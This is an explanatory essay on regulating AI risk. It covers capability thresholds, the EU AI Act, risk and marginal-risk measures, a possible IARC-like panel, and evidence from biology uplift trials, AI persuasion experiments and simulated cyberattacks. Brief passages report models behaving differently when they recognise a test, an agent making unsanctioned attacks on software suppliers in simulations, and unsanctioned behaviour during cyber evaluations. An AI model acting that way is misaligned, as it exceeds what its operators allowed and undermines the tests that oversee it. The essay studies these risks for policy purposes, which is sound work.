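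Since 2023, several developers have published policies based on *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which they promise extra safeguards or restrictions. The promises are usually conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security, limit access and monitor use.

A developer first has to decide when to test. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the AI company Anthropic comprehensively assessed a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the phrase meant at least four times the effective computing power, or six months' worth of further training. Testers then tried to draw out the model's best performance with its safety mechanisms off.

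Companies respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its "high" level and requires development to stop at "critical". Amazon won't release a model that meets its thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

The EU's AI Act also bases its strictest rules for general-purpose models on capability. These rules concern "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A code of practice describes how developers of the most advanced models can comply, including by evaluating the models, protecting them from theft, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

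The main advantage of a capability threshold is that developers can apply it before anyone is exposed. In the invented example, testers could find out in a laboratory whether the model can exploit software flaws, but not how many of 50 million people want to attack a hospital. Khlaaf argues that general models have too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate their risk without first defining the conditions in which they will operate. She wants developers to define those conditions, but until they do, the difficulty of evaluating risk is a good reason to begin with capability. Waiting for evidence of harm is especially dangerous when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can't recall the copies.

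Critics can reply that this approach treats very different deployments alike. A rule withholding the invented model from everyone would stop specialists from using it to fix flaws. The tests are also imperfect, since some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Training computation is only a stand-in for capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training would miss.

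The first objection is weaker than it looks, because crossing a threshold usually leads to further steps. Many frameworks then require the developer to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, or to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The capability result is therefore a reason to carry out a risk assessment, much as IARC's defenders think a hazard classification should be.

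But that second step has to be done well. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on whether testers find problems in a finished model. They point out that aircraft engineers make decisions throughout a plane's design to reduce the chance of an accident, as well as checking that it doesn't crash in tests. On this view, an AI developer should be able to explain what it did during training to limit dangerous capabilities, as well as what its tests found.

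### Acting on risk in context

The AI Act's second trigger depends on what a system is for. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) divides the Act's rules into three levels. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses largely unregulated.

Under these rules, the same capability can have different legal consequences depending on its use. The Act generally bans systems that infer workers' emotions, but allows them for medical or safety reasons. A model that helps judges interpret the law can be high-risk, while a much more capable model that plans holidays may not be.

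The case for regulating AI by use is that harm depends on the situation, and a capability test leaves most of the situation out. A wrong answer wastes a tourist's afternoon, but it could also send a defendant to prison for years. Considering the use also lets regulators weigh the harm against the benefits and leave harmless uses alone.

But legislators drew up the Act's high-risk list by judging in advance which uses were dangerous, not by measuring their risks. Gasiola and colleagues report that neither the Act's impact assessment nor later official guidelines gave a specific method for calculating risk. A company can also avoid the high-risk label for a listed use if it judges that its system poses no significant risk.

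Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which companies choose measurements that make their systems look safer. Suppose an AI tool for judges misstates the law in 1 of every 500 answers, and a court asks it 5,000 questions a year. The company can report a 0.2% chance of error per answer, while a critic can report that the court is almost certain to get at least one wrong answer a year and will get about ten on average. Both are right, because they measure different events.

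Combining probability with severity also requires deciding how much weight to give rare catastrophes. One certain death a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths have the same average toll, but a government might reasonably spend more to prevent the second. Some developers combine the two in a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability (how hard a problem is to detect and predict) to get a number from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a rare catastrophe that is hard to detect scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4), and a common but much milder problem that is easier to detect can score the same (4 × 2 × 2).

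A *risk threshold* would replace such scores with a limit on the risk itself. Aviation and nuclear power use numerical limits, but AI developers' frameworks typically don't. If a regulator allowed the invented model to cause no more than 0.1 extra attacks a year, the specialists' version would pass and the public version, at 0.5, would fail. With filters that stopped 99.9% of misuse instead of 99%, the public version would cause 0.05 and pass. The decision would depend on measuring the filters' failures very precisely and on guessing how many attackers there are.

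Some companies instead consider *marginal risk*, which is how much a model adds to existing risk. This matters when deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it may achieve little if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report gave existing non-AI technology as an example of a baseline, while the 2026 edition compares a model with the risk from "existing models or other technologies". If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). A developer that reports marginal risk should therefore also compare the model with a fixed starting point.

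Capability is the better trigger for an investigation, because developers can test it early, without knowing who the users will be. It is a poor basis for the final decision, because it is the same whether a model is released to a thousand vetted specialists or to the whole public. A risk estimate can account for that difference, but only if someone outside the company can check its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

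### Could there be an IARC for AI?

An independent panel could do some of that checking. A brief search found no proposal to model such a panel on IARC, though one may exist. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues' *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023) was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggests the UN could have governments collect data on AI risks and report back, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics and other UN bodies do for aviation and nuclear safety.

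IARC's published rules for grading evidence would still be useful. A panel could use them to grade the evidence that a model can help novices build a weapon as sufficient, limited or inadequate, and leave governments to decide what to do. Companies would then no longer be the only judges of their own tests.

IARC relies on public studies, but AI companies keep much of the relevant information private, so an AI panel modeled on IARC would need access to their models and test results. It would also have to work much faster than IARC, which announces its reviews about a year ahead, because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Each finding would need to include its date, the exact version of the model and the tools that testers gave it, because a later version with the same name could pose a different hazard.

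## How well measured AI capability predicts harm in use

Restricting a model because of a dangerous capability makes sense only if scores on tests of that capability are related to what people can do with the model. By late 2026, researchers had compared test scores with results closer to real use in biology and persuasion, and had built realistic simulations for hacking. In biology, models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. In persuasion, the AI's advantage held when real money was involved but faded within months.

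### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices using AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own. The novices therefore scored much lower with AI than the AI could score alone.

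Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The virology test involves no laboratory work. A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

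Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

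| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at a typical task (estimate) | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the first row is weak evidence either way. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If AI truly doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

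The last row comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards because so few people had finished. It pools all five tasks and estimates that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 26% less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The AI most likely helped a little.

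That is less than most people had expected. The researchers had planned for 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which might welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

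### Wrong advice, newer models and experts

The result could mean that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected untrained people to find hard.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, so 41% of people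 with a workable plan succeeded.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, about 25 would have succeeded at that rate, instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, some of the failures came from bad advice, which a better model could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but they compared only the advice and did not test the newer models with novices in a laboratory.

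No later randomized laboratory trial seems to have appeared by November 2026. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to yield statistically significant results. It had ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, came to a more worrying conclusion in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. These findings don't necessarily contradict the trial. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and the second finding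 doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI. In Hong's trial, 69% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI.

The trial also provides almost no evidence about experts, who may be more dangerous because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should report uplift separately for different kinds of users, because a lone novice lacks hands-on skill while a group can pool its members' skills and equipment. It adds that states may gain less in relative terms, since they already have experts, but that even a modest gain could have greater consequences when a state is the user.

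Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and raises a trained virologist's chance from 20% to 24%. The novice's relative increase is larger, but the virologist's absolute increase is 40 times as large. There are many more novices than virologists, so the total risk also depends on how many people in each group want to try.

Even a large effect in the laboratory might lead to a smaller one outside it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a prediction, but it is one of the few attempts to connect a test result to harm.

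### Persuasion and real money

Researchers can study persuasion in conditions much closer to real use, because they can let an AI persuade people without endangering anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question in an online chat with an AI or a human, without being told which. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else.

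| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, lost even though they helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

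A change in opinion measured on a scale is also a test result, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on opinions can be unrelated to its effects on behaviour. So in the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

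In this case, the AI's lead in opinion tests carried over to what people did, but £1 is a small sum and the effect didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Among people who answered the opinion questions again five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

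The AI's advantage also depended on the length and speed of its replies. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A test of fast text chat may therefore overestimate what the same model could do in a slower medium.

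Giving to charity isn't a harm, but a fraudster could use the same ability. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and the AI's true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

How much harm persuasive AI does will probably depend more on exposure than on skill. Suppose a campaign's volunteers hold 10,000 chats and shift opinion by 7 points in each, while an AI holds 2 million chats and shifts it by 13. The AI's greater skill less than doubles the effect of each chat, but it holds 200 times as many. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect exposure to matter more for mass persuasion. They point out that campaigners would find it hard to get people to chat for as long as their paid participants did, a median of 14 minutes.

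### Simulated attacks and defended networks

Hacking tests usually take place on a *cyber range*, an imitation network that nobody depends on. In The Last Ones, an exercise from the UK AI Security Institute, an AI must break into an imitation company and steal data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that this takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and that the AI's score depends on how many milestones it reaches. The testers run the exercise five times, on budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

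In December 2025 the institute reported that leading models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, according to a summary by the trade association techUK. Models have improved since then. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on several imitation networks and found that the systems could exploit real flaws in websites, move through internal networks and alter their attacks to get past some defences. But results varied widely between attempts, and the systems often failed in the many steps that follow a break-in. They also left warning signs when the network had defences.

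Those warning signs matter more in a real company than in an exercise that counts milestones. Suppose an AI carries out all 32 steps correctly, but each step has a 5% chance of alerting the security staff, who then lock it out. It would finish undetected about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 10% chance per step, it would finish about 3% of the time.

Such an AI can still do harm despite its low success rate. A criminal who aimed it at 1,000 companies with the stronger defences would get into about 34 of them. Many companies have weaker defences, so a range without alert defenders may imitate some targets fairly well.

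Much of the public evidence about actual misuse comes from AI companies' reports on the accounts they catch. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one that Anthropic published in September 2026 as part of their evidence that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations with the public. Such reports can establish that people misuse AI, but not how much, because companies can't report misuse they don't notice. A company also may not know whether an attacker succeeded, or would have done just as well without its model.

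### Where the parallel with carcinogens fails

Unlike chemicals, AI models are soon replaced by more capable ones. On one public leaderboard cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A careful study of Claude Opus 4.8 could be badly out of date for someone using GPT-6 Astra. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during Hong's trial, although the researchers added some new releases along the way.

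Better tools or more computing time can raise a model's score, so someone else may do better with a model that tested poorly. The trial of novices may also understate what people can do with AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and METR points out that people may take months to learn to use a model well or build useful tools on top of it.

Unlike a solvent in a factory, an attacker can also adapt to safeguards, by trying another model if one refuses to help. Defenders adapt too, for example by repairing software flaws that an AI has found, so a rise in capability can even reduce successful attacks for a while.

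AI agents can also do things that no user asked for, a kind of risk that counting malicious users would miss. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Exposure to AI can also be harder to reverse. Banning a food additive should reduce how much of it people consume, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open model. Hong's trial is relevant here because its participants used AI without safety filters, as someone could with an altered copy of an open model.

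Finally, testing an AI agent can itself be dangerous, as incidents of unsanctioned behaviour during cyber evaluations showed in 2026. By contrast, feeding saccharin to rats puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk.

### What would count as exposure data

Exposure data for a carcinogen might be air measurements in a factory or a survey of how much bacon people eat. The nearest equivalents for AI are records of who uses a model, what they ask for, what the model is allowed to do and what happens afterwards. No single organization holds all of these records.

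| Data | Who holds it | What it could show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Companies that run the models | How many people make dangerous requests, and how often filters stop them | Private copies of open models |
| Agents' permissions and activity logs | The companies that run or use the agents | What agents could reach and what they did | Actions that nobody logged |
| Incident databases | Researchers and public bodies | Which harms have occurred | Incidents that nobody reports |
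| Records of crime and illness | Police, hospitals, insurers and victims | Whether harm is increasing | Whether anyone used AI |

Usage records can change how researchers interpret a result. The success rates in Hong's trial suggested that AI helped little, but the conversations and notebooks showed that some participants had failed because of wrong advice. Outside trials, companies hold most of these conversations and have good reasons not to publish them. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow most transcripts from the persuasion experiments to be shared, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. A company could instead publish summary figures, such as the number of dangerous requests per million users, and let an independent auditor check them against the records.

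Incident databases are easier to open to the public, but incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. Suppose a database records 20 serious AI-assisted frauds one year and 40 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, frauds per use fell by a third, although the number of victims doubled. Better reporting could also raise the count even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

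Even complete records wouldn't show how much harm AI had added, since some of the frauds would have happened anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about persuasion. Someone who talks to an AI about politics might otherwise have read a misleading leaflet, or nothing at all, and researchers need to know which before they can estimate the effect on society.

### Acting before there are data

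These records would be most useful for common harms, such as fraud, and of little use for an extremely rare harm that might kill millions of people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that experts disagree about the danger partly because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened.

The lack of attacks is only slightly reassuring. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate, four years without one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to about three every four years. The rate may also change as models improve. Waiting for enough attacks to estimate the risk properly would be absurd.

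The risk depends heavily on how many people want to carry out such an attack. Transformer's article quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that many people may have the motive but only average ability, and that AI could supply the skill they lack. Hong's trial is some evidence that mid-2025 models could not do this. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, since the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

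False alarms also do harm. Suppose people send a model 10 million biology questions a day, 10 of them from would-be attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block 9 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. If each mistake wastes five minutes, students and scientists lose more than 8,000 hours a day. That loss could be justified if the filter prevents a pandemic, but not if the blocked attackers would have failed anyway or could easily use an open model. And if warnings about AI become routine, people may ignore a justified one, much as Californians can ignore cancer warnings that appear in so many places.

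The amount of evidence a decision requires should therefore depend on how easily it can be reversed. METR suggests that a developer may tolerate a somewhat higher risk for a few months if it can tighten a model's safeguards later and misuse is unlikely. A developer can also easily loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it should need good evidence of safety first. A high score on a written test is enough reason to ask for that evidence.

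METR also recommends large randomized trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate for one of the leading written biology tests, but it took four people more than a year. METR thinks a gain of about 15 percentage points in a future trial would help clarify the implications for policy. Developers would need working filters by then, because filters take months to build. Practice beforehand would give developers time to reduce the number of harmless questions the filters block.
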